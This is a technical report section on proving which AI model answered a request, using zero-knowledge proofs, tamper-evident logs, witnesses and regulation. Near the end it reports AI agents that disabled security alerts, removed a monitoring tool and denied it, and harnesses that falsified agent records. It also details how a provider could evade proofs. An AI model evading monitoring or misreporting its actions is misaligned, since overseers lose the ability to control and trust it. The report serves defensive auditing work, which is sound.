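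Sumcheck by itself isn't zero-knowledge. Suppose g had been secret and the two parties had repeated the example with 5 as the first challenge. The prover's second message would then have been 15y + 15, which, combined with the messages from the first run, would have let the verifier work out all of g. Sable has the same weakness, because every proof reveals a few more encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the entire model, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

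To prevent such leaks, the prover can commit to a random formula h. The verifier then picks a multiplier r, and the two run sumcheck on g + r × h, which makes the messages look random. The prover also has to hide the parts of the weight commitment that it opens. According to ZKProof (2020), researchers have combined sumcheck with cryptographic commitments to get proofs that are short and zero-knowledge.

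With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can give a foreign regulator evidence about a closed model without letting the weights leave the country. But the user's question and the model's answer are usually part of the claim being proved, so the regulator has to see them unless the system is designed to hide them too.

### Why most systems prove an integer version

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after almost every operation. This suits graphics processors, but sumcheck relies on the ordinary rules of algebra, under which the order of additions doesn't change the result. Rounding makes the result depend on the order, so a prover can't apply sumcheck directly to the processor's additions. A prover could fix the order and prove every rounding step separately, but one entry of a matrix product can involve thousands of additions, each with its own rounding.

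An integer version avoids most of this work. Solberg converts the weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127, with scales that are powers of two. The products and their sums are then exact, and the prover has to round only once, after adding everything up. The sums can't wrap around because they stay below about 530 million, and the prime in Sable is about 2.1 billion. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve also replaces the model with an integer version and uses tables for softmax and similar steps.

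The proof then applies to the integer version, which can give different answers from the original. Suppose the original model gives two tokens scores of 7.3 and 7.4 and picks the second. If the integer version rounds both scores to 7, it has to break the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. As with recomputation, picking a different token at one near-tie can change the rest of the answer.

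A provider can solve this by serving the integer version to its users, as Solberg intends. If it serves the original, it may be unable to prove an honest answer. Song proposes to prove the floating-point computation directly. The proof covers a random sample of steps and shows that each result is within the rounding error allowed for that step. Each check starts from the numbers the model actually used, so small errors don't build up across layers. This proof supports a weaker claim because it tolerates a certain share of wrong steps.

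To serve an integer version, Heron would need a new registry entry and new safety tests, as it did for the 4-bit copy in May.

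## What current zero-knowledge systems prove and what they cost

In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, a single graphics processor could prove a pass of a 400-billion-parameter model over 1,024 tokens in about a minute. But the newest systems prove different things, so their speeds mean little unless we know what each one proves.

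The three systems that matter most here are FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026; its Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anyone can download and run FlashProve, whereas in October Anthropic had reported only a prototype for checking its own production service. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Sable comes from Solberg, at the company MoonMath.ai. FlashProve-Next, despite its name, is a separate project by Song, an independent researcher.

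### How much of an answer a proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that the committed model ranks one particular token highest after a given text. Suppose a user sends Heron a 200-token question and gets a 300-token answer. A default proof can show that the model would write the last token after the 499 before it. It doesn't show that the same model wrote the other 299 tokens of the answer.

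Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, describes an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but a token can pass without being the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes. The question and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the choice of every token and the point where the reply stops. Solberg tested this on a small model by corrupting every message of a proof in turn, using different weights, and submitting tokens that didn't follow from the seed. The verifier rejected every attempt.

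The exact statement has a drawback for commercial providers, because the verifier must see the full text that the model read, including any system prompt. If the provider adds a secret instruction, the proof is about a different text and the verifier rejects it. A provider can also refuse requests until a user's nonce produces a seed the provider likes, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

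*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every generated token, but on smaller models. It proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

### Proving a sample of the steps

FlashProve-Next samples steps from the provider's ordinary floating-point run. The software records intermediate values while the model runs, and the prover commits to this record after the response is finished. The proof shows that the provider holds a record that fits the committed configuration and leads to this response. It also shows that the share of the computation outside the permitted rounding error and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public thresholds.

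Both thresholds are 0.5 by default. Song is open about what this means: a provider may skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. Lower thresholds need more samples, and the proving cost grows roughly in proportion:

| Share of bad steps tolerated | Samples | Cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
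| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The 315 samples consist of 105 from each of three pools of steps. If half the steps in a pool are bad, the chance that all 105 samples miss them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a one in two trillion chance of escaping detection. But if 1% of the steps are bad, the samples miss them 35% of the time. The provider derives the samples from a hash and can retry in private, so it would need about three attempts on average to escape detection. Another mode limits retries by taking its randomness from outside the provider, and uses 153 samples for a weaker guarantee.

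Song chose the defaults to catch providers that cut costs. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every step of that response is bad. Mixing two models within one response would require keeping both in memory and would save at most half the cost. These arguments don't help a regulator who worries that a provider changes a few words on a political topic. Song lists small output changes among the things that FlashProve-Next does not protect against.

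The guarantee also doesn't rule out some ways of skipping a lot of computation. A provider could blank out the earlier text in all but the first few layers of the model while keeping later steps consistent with each other. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the earlier text, with only about 4% of the computation counting as bad. Nobody has measured how much it would harm the answers. Song considers the attack too exotic to defend against, but a state trying to evade an agreement might use it.

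*Seal, Then Sample* applies sampling to a larger model, Llama-2-70B. Lim and Yong divided one run into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 21 minutes: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If one of the 161 pieces in between had been false, the sample would have had a 1.9% chance of including it. The prototype doesn't hide the model's weights.

*NANOZK* proves each layer of a model separately. When proving every layer would take too much computation, it proves only those estimated to matter most. For a model the size of GPT-2, it took 43 seconds to produce a proof of only 6.9 kilobytes.

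### Hiding the weights many times over

Of the three main systems, only FlashProve has shown a complete proof that hides the weights of a large model. It commits to the weights together with random values that mask them. Each proof opens the commitment at a few positions, which weakens the masking, so the provider can use one commitment for only a limited number of proofs.

The limit is 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A provider that proves requests one at a time can prove only 688,127. A service that proved a million answers a day in full batches would use up its commitment in 16 or 17 days.

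Making a new commitment takes only about 39 minutes. Registering each one takes more work, because Heron would need an auditor or a separate proof to confirm that it contains the same weights.

Song's commitment avoids this limit, but the mathematical argument that the fastest version of FlashProve-Next hides everything it should is still incomplete. To stop Sable's proofs from leaking the weights, Solberg plans to wrap each one in a much smaller zero-knowledge proof that Sable's verifier accepted it. Only parts of this layer exist so far.

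Errors in the software could undermine any of these guarantees. Claude helped build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team stated the protocol's main guarantees (soundness, completeness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference verifier in Lean. Both gave the same result on every test proof.

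Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The Lean work also doesn't cover the prover program. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. A regulator therefore needs a careful audit of the verifier, and a provider with closed weights also needs one of the prover.

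### Time, hardware and money

The published tests used very different models and proved different statements:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights |
| What the proof checks | One token after a text of 1,024 | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens with its prompt | 153 random samples |
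| GPU time per proof | 9 seconds in a batch of 24, 59 seconds alone | 92.5 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to verify | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

FlashProve is a large advance over the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Maverick is a mixture of experts that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so the prover has to cover only those. FlashProve also loads the weights one layer at a time, so it needs only a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and about 290 gigabytes in the host computer. The test used a public copy of the model with 4-bit weights.

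*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports speeds of 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 and 17 tokens a second for a single request. These figures count the tokens the model reads. The default policy checks only one token per 1,024-token text, so at the batched speed the H100 checks one about every nine seconds. Checking all 300 tokens of Heron's answer with separate default proofs could take up to 46 minutes.

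Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software. According to Song, the baseline is the time the model takes to process a finished text. Generating an answer token by token takes longer, so the ratio would be lower for services that generate long answers.

Sable's overhead is similar. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own software for the integer model, and about 90 times as long as in a fast standard program. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, proving a text of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and proving one of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Proving four 4,096-token texts together costs 4.4 cents each, but the verifier needs all four conversations, so a provider can't combine different customers' requests unless an auditor is allowed to see them all.

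FlashProve-Next has the fastest verification but offers little evidence about large models. The 450-second result was for a model about one fiftieth the size of Sable's. Tests on Qwen3-4B used a handful of samples, and a test on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B covered one part of the proof and used public weights. Song checked the rounding limits on five models, and none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic failed. That supports the claim that honest providers will pass, but it doesn't show what resources a full proof would need for a commercial model.

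If the weights are public, the user can take on part of the work instead. With *Maverick* (2026), a scheme that shares its name with the Llama model, the server only runs normal inference, and the user's computer checks the server's matrix arithmetic. For Llama 4, the user must store about 39 gigabytes of weights and other data.

### An audit budget

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose Heron serves an open model with Sable's integer arithmetic and answers a million requests a day, each 4,096 tokens long including the answer. It commits to the day's records, and a regulator then picks one in 1,000 at random:

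```
GPU time:      1,000 × 92.5 seconds = 92,500 seconds = 25.7 hours
Cost:          25.7 hours × $2.50   = $64
Proofs:        1,000 × 134.8 MiB    = 132 GiB
Verification:  1,000 × 18.8 seconds = 5.2 hours on one processor core
```

Two GPUs could produce these proofs in a little over half a day. The audit would add about 5% to the GPU time Heron spends on inference if answers were only 16 tokens long, as in Solberg's tests. The percentage would usually be lower, because for the same total length of prompt and answer, a longer answer takes more time to generate but hardly any more to prove. Proving all million answers would occupy about 1,070 GPUs around the clock, cost $64,000 a day and produce 129 TiB of proofs.

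The sampling formula for recomputation applies here too. For a 99% chance of finding at least one bad answer, Heron's regulator would need:

| Share of bad answers | Proofs | Days at 1,000 a day | Cost | Size of all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 0.5 | $29 | 60 GiB |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 4.6 | $296 | 606 GiB |
| 0.03% | 15,349 | 15.3 | $986 | 2,021 GiB |

Money is therefore not the main obstacle to an audit of this kind. Exact proofs also avoid most of the false alarms that are a problem for recomputation when cheating is rare, because an honest answer from the integer model has a valid proof unless it falls outside the range the arithmetic can handle. Solberg looked for out-of-range cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 long texts designed to cause trouble, and found none, so a missing proof would be a strong reason to investigate.

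The budget works only for open weights. At 1,000 proofs a day, Sable would reveal a closed model completely in about 19 days.

With FlashProve, a closed-model provider could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day in about 2.6 hours on one H100, with 19 gigabytes of proofs. At 42 batches a day, the commitment would last for decades. But under the default policy, the regulator would get only one checked token per request. FlashProve-Next is designed to cover whole responses from closed models, with the tolerance described above, but the computing time and storage it would need at this scale are unknown.

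### Whether the proved model is the one users get

A critic can object that FlashProve, Sable and *Seal, Then Sample* prove integer versions that nobody uses, because providers serve the floating-point originals.

In early experiments, Lim and Yong converted TinyLlama, a small open model, to integer arithmetic but kept too few digits in the values passed between layers, and the converted model produced nonsense. A proof system would still have proved that this output was computed correctly. Keeping about 24 bits instead of 12 fixed the problem, but the integer version still chose the same top token as the original at only about 85% of positions in a test text. Lim and Yong would have the provider measure and report this agreement for each registered version. They also warn that a proof made by rerunning the integer version is not evidence that the original ran.

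Solberg would serve the integer version to everyone, and its speed makes this plausible. It generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single user, slightly more than an ordinary 8-bit version of the same model. With 32 users at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the ordinary version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

Users would also get a slightly worse model. Solberg compared the integer version and an ordinary 8-bit version with the 16-bit original of Qwen2.5-32B:

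| | Original | Ordinary 8-bit | Integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token as the original | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths problems | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than for the original model. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model would remove about a third of this increase, but Solberg estimates that it would lengthen proving time by 30–68%.

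Average scores can hide changes in behaviour. The integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, scored 1.7 percentage points lower on the maths problems, mostly because its style changed. It began 527 of 1,319 answers by reasoning aloud, while the original did so in 92. Solberg did not test whether the model's safety had also changed.

The top choice of FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Anthropic did not test how well the integer model performs tasks. If Heron served the original, and differences occurred independently at the 6.8% rate in its answers, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match the integer model's top choice throughout. The looser optional policy may let more of these honest answers pass, but it also lets a dishonest provider choose from more words.

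Song's method answers the objection most directly, since it needs no integer version and providers would not have to give up speed or accuracy. Providers would instead ask regulators to accept the method's thresholds. A regulator concerned that providers might substitute a cheaper model might accept them, but one concerned about a few altered sentences should prefer an exact proof and require the provider to serve the integer version.

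If a Sable proof is for the answer that a user received, it doesn't matter which software produced that answer, because the registered model gives exactly the same one. But as with recomputation, the regulator also needs to get the text from users, since Heron could submit valid proofs of answers that nobody received.

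## Logs that reveal any later change

An audit of past answers starts from the provider's own records, so the auditor needs to know whether anyone has changed them since they were written. Whoever controls a disk can alter or erase what is on it. Cryptography lets someone who kept the right information detect such a change but does not prevent it, so "tamper-evident" describes these logs more accurately than "immutable", the word vendors often use.

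### Building the log

Suppose Heron writes one entry for every answer. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

If Heron later edits entry 1, the hashes no longer match. But Heron can recalculate all of them, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. Only someone who kept an earlier hash can detect this, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, gives operators the latest hash to store outside its database.

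In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested such protections on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions by editing or deleting entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Grouping the entries into Merkle trees and fixing each root exposed all ten changes. Recording an action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so a million entries a day would fill about half a gigabyte.

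Merkle trees also make proofs much shorter. To show that entry 1 belongs to a hash chain, Heron would have to hand over every later entry. With a Merkle tree of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash. After a year at a million answers a day, an inclusion proof would need at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

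Heron signs the root together with the number of entries. Engineers call this signed snapshot a checkpoint. As the log grows, Heron must also prove that each new checkpoint only adds entries to the previous one. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Let m be the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, s the hash for entries 5 and 6, and t the hash for entries 7 and 8:

```
yesterday's root = H(m, s)
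today's root     = H(m, H(s, t))
```

Heron sends m, s and t, and the auditor calculates both roots. If they match the signed ones, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because m and s cover them. This is a consistency proof, and it also stays small. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

An inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest of its kind. In July, Heron could give a regulator a valid proof for its March registry entry and leave out the two later ones. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same limitation in a service for looking up people's encryption keys. For now, someone who wants the full history has to download the whole log.

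### Different logs for different countries

Heron could also keep two logs, showing regulators in Germany one that lists every change of model and regulators in Singapore another that omits the switch to 4-bit weights. Each log would pass every check described so far. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, in which two logs begin the same way and then diverge. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle trees exposed any of them.

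The two regulators can discover the split view by comparing checkpoints. If Heron has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, those signatures prove to anyone that it kept two logs. If the numbers of entries differ, the regulators can ask Heron for a consistency proof between the checkpoints, which it won't be able to produce.

Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. It needs few resources because it keeps little data and never reads the entries. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting split views takes several. *tlog cosignature* has users check for a quorum of witness signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. The signatures are also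 dated, so the operator can't hide recent entries by presenting an old checkpoint.

Valsorda's keyserver requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting logs would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. But one dishonest witness could sign both logs while each of the other two saw only one. One of the three witnesses belongs to Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the keyserver. If the keyserver required signatures from three of four witnesses, two conflicting logs would need six signatures. At least two witnesses would then have to sign both, so one dishonest witness could not hide the conflict alone.

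More simply, regulators could require every checkpoint to carry a signature from each country's witness. Each regulator would then have to trust only its own country's witness, but any country could stop the log by refusing to sign.

Public witnesses are still at an early stage. According to Transparency.dev, volunteers around the world maintain 15 devices, but a single team at Google is behind the whole network. On the same site, the team describes its own witness for production use as still in preparation.

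### The experience of Certificate Transparency

The largest test of such logs has been on the web. A website identifies itself with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. Anyone who obtains a certificate for someone else's site can impersonate it. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that site owners can find false ones.

The first Certificate Transparency standard dates from 2013. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that browsers could not require it of all websites at once without breaking many of them. It now covers billions of certificates, and Apple is among the companies that require it. A certificate authority can no longer issue a widely accepted certificate without leaving a public record.

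But someone still has to check the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company learned of them from outsiders and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

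Cloudflare had offered its customers alerts about new certificates since 2019. In a statement quoted by Red Hot Cyber, it said that its own alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, were not filtered well enough, and were too noisy to switch on for all its domains. In another case, described in Red Sift's *certificate transparency visibility gap*, someone obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and intercepted its traffic, allegedly on behalf of German law enforcement. The certificate appeared in the public logs, which nobody was checking.

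Reading the logs is a large job. One monitoring company's database of all the certificate logs takes up 51 terabytes, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. A regulator that requires an inference log must therefore also pay for someone to read it and decide in advance which entries should raise an alarm. Red Sift points out that even a log few people read has some deterrent value, because a cheat can't tell who is watching and can't remove the entry later.

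### SCITT and logs of AI software

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has extended this approach from certificates to any signed statement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe the design, called SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They wrote it for software supply chains, but it would also suit a registry of models.

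To use it, Heron would sign a registry entry and send it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the entry meets its published rules, then adds the entry to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The evaluator could register its test report in the same way. Heron could also register one entry with several services, so that regulators in different countries could each rely on a service they trust.

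The SCITT architecture became a standard in June 2026, but the IETF hasn't finished the rest. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust*, the standard for the programming interface is with the editors, and the IETF's steering group will consider one of the receipt formats on 17 December. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only that the issuer made a statement, not that the statement is true, and that issuers can choose not to register some statements. They advise users to reject any statement that comes without a receipt from a service they trust.

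Some private AI services already log their software. Apple runs some of its AI features on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. It publishes the measurement of each software release for these servers in a public log, and its devices send requests only to servers running software in that log. Miller describes public logs of attestations and code changes that let auditors check later what a service ran on a given day. These logs make it hard to secretly serve one customer a special version, because that version would have to appear in the log. They also keep flawed versions on record, but someone has to find the flaws, and teemoon's reviewers missed part of the flaw at NEAR AI.

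### When a blockchain adds something

Some designs store the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The Agent Flight Recorder puts 32 bytes there for every 100 actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work on a test network and estimated a fee of $6.89 per root on Ethereum, a large blockchain, or about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. The fee doesn't depend on how many entries a root covers, so Heron could store one root an hour for about $165 a day on Ethereum, or about 6 cents a day on the cheaper network. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last stored root.

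The alternatives to a blockchain are a signature from the operator, a transparency log or a timestamping service. All of these require the parties to agree beforehand on whose key or service to trust. A blockchain is useful when they can't, for example because the companies in a dispute had never heard of each other when their agents exchanged tasks.

Regulators who want to check a particular provider are a known group, so they can appoint witnesses and get the same protection against split views. Even two rival states could do this if each ran a witness and every checkpoint needed both witnesses' signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper for parties that have agreed on an auditor, although they did not compare the options in tests.

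Users of a blockchain also have to know which account belongs to Heron, since Heron could otherwise publish two histories under two accounts. The blockchain holds only the roots, so if Heron loses or withholds the entries, the root proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### What to record and what to delete

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. To support the claim about which model produced an answer, an inference log could contain:

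| What to record | Form in the log | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | Plain text | Finding gaps and backdated entries |
| Model commitment | Plain text | Comparison with the registry |
| Question, system prompt, answer and random seed | Hash with a secret random number | Comparison with the user's copy, recomputation |
| Decisions by filters and routing | Hash with a secret random number | Checking which model should have answered |
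| Fingerprint, attestation or proof | Hash | Confirming evidence that the provider stores elsewhere |
| Each action by an agent | Hash with a secret random number | Comparison with records that others keep |

For agents, Bindschaedler and colleagues would record the proposed action, the rules the software checked, any human approval, what ran and what changed as a result. They would also record the sources the agent had read, its software versions and who delegated the task. They would leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid customers from logging it. Zhao stresses that the record must include details such as an email's recipient and attachment, because an approval to "send an email" could otherwise cover any message.

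Questions and answers often contain personal data, which a provider may have to delete, but removing an entry would make the log fail its checks. The provider can instead store the encrypted text elsewhere and put only a hash in the log, computed from the text and a secret random number. To delete the data, the provider destroys the text, its encryption key and the random number. The hash remains, so the log still passes every check. *aiAuthZ* deletes old text in a similar way and adds an entry that records the deletion.

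A plain hash would not protect data that people can guess, such as short questions or email addresses. Valsorda therefore built the keyserver's log with hashes that only the key holder can calculate but anyone can verify. If a user asks for deletion, the service stops giving out the value that connects that person to their entries.

The provider also has to destroy the right keys. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But the software derives all the keys in a batch from a single key, and anyone who still has that key can recreate the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that deleting data by destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining times and labels reveal.

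Deletion also limits the audit, because nobody can recompute an answer after the text is gone. A provider might cite privacy as a reason to delete answers it wants to hide. The regulator should set a minimum storage period and draw its sample before the period ends. If the text of a sampled answer goes missing early, the provider has failed to support that entry.

### Missing and false entries

All these protections apply only after Heron logs an entry, so they can't detect an answer it never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

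*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, usually also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

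They then compared the records with a second log that the harness could not alter, which recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Anything that appeared only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified records. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People who saw only the harness's record noticed 37% of the alterations in another set.

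The second log also revealed unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model asks for several actions at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the harness.

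The second log's position matters as much as its contents. In one experiment, altered software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had recorded the failed test's exit code. The system being recorded must also be unable to alter or disable the log. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had switched off alerts to its security team and another had removed a monitoring tool and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

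In their experiments, Dai and colleagues assumed that the company operating the agent was honest and treated the harness as untrusted. To check the operator, they compared their log with the model provider's copies of 708 requests, and all of them matched exactly. If the provider is also untrusted, someone other than the provider has to keep the copies used for comparison.

Zhao proves that the need for independent records can't be avoided. Suppose a suspect takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log. If the independent records are the same as they would have been without the action, no method of checking can tell the two cases apart, even if the suspect signed every log entry correctly. Proving a violation is easier than proving that none occurred, because one well-documented case is enough.

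Users could keep the second record of Heron's answers. Their software, which would have to come from someone other than Heron, would reject any answer that arrived without a receipt and check that the logged hash matched the text on the screen. Heron would have to give each user the random number needed to check the hash. Collecting witness signatures added less than a second in Valsorda's keyserver, so the delay might be acceptable. If not, the receipt could follow the answer.

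Not every user has to check. By the sampling formula, if Heron left 0.1% of its answers out of the log, 4,603 checks of randomly chosen answers would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing answer. This works only if Heron can't tell which users will check.

A log entry can match the user's text and still name the wrong model. Users can't detect that, so the regulator needs recomputation, attestation or a zero-knowledge proof for a sample of the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the logging software in a TEE, which would show that nobody had altered the software. But Heron could send some requests to a second machine that has no log, and if the users making those requests belong to Heron or its government, they have no reason to report a missing receipt. The verifier then needs a source of entries that doesn't depend on users, such as a network tap that copies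 the traffic entering and leaving the building.

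## Using the evidence with regulators at home and abroad

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a provider to prove cryptographically which version of a model it ran. But several require logs, safety reports or audits that are of little use unless the regulator knows which version they describe. Proof of the version could help providers comply with these requirements and help regulators check that they have.

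### Logs and evaluations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is high-risk if people use it for purposes such as hiring, lending or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can monitor them and spot risks or substantial modifications. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The list omits the model version, and the article doesn't mention protecting logs against later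 changes.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some providers will therefore want to show that their system's design has not changed significantly. An unchanged model commitment would support that claim, but a changed one would not refute it, because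 a hash doesn't show whether a change is significant.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office since August 2026. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* says the Commission can ask for a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

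*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can ask for: the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. An expert with this access could hash the weights and recompute answers, so secret weights are less of an obstacle for the Commission than for most foreign regulators. But access in July shows only what is on the machines then, so the expert needs records from June to find out what users received that month.

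The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, where this is needed to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the provider from collecting the test questions, but it also creates a legitimate reason for answers to be missing from the log. In addition, a provider that has to switch off logging for certain requests knows that they come from an evaluator. It might be better for the log to record a hash of each of these requests, while only the Commission keeps the text and the random number needed to check the hash.

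The amended Act also gives the AI Office powers over systems, such as most well-known chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The Office can order a company to retain data, but its officials can enter business premises only in the EU. If the model runs in Virginia, the Office has to rely on remote access and on what the company sends, so evidence that it can check from a distance is most useful there.

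The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a request for a model commitment. It includes a form with a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. However, the address can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

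### State laws in the US

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as based on the same template. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A model registry would help the authorities work out which version was involved in an incident and whether the published report covers it.

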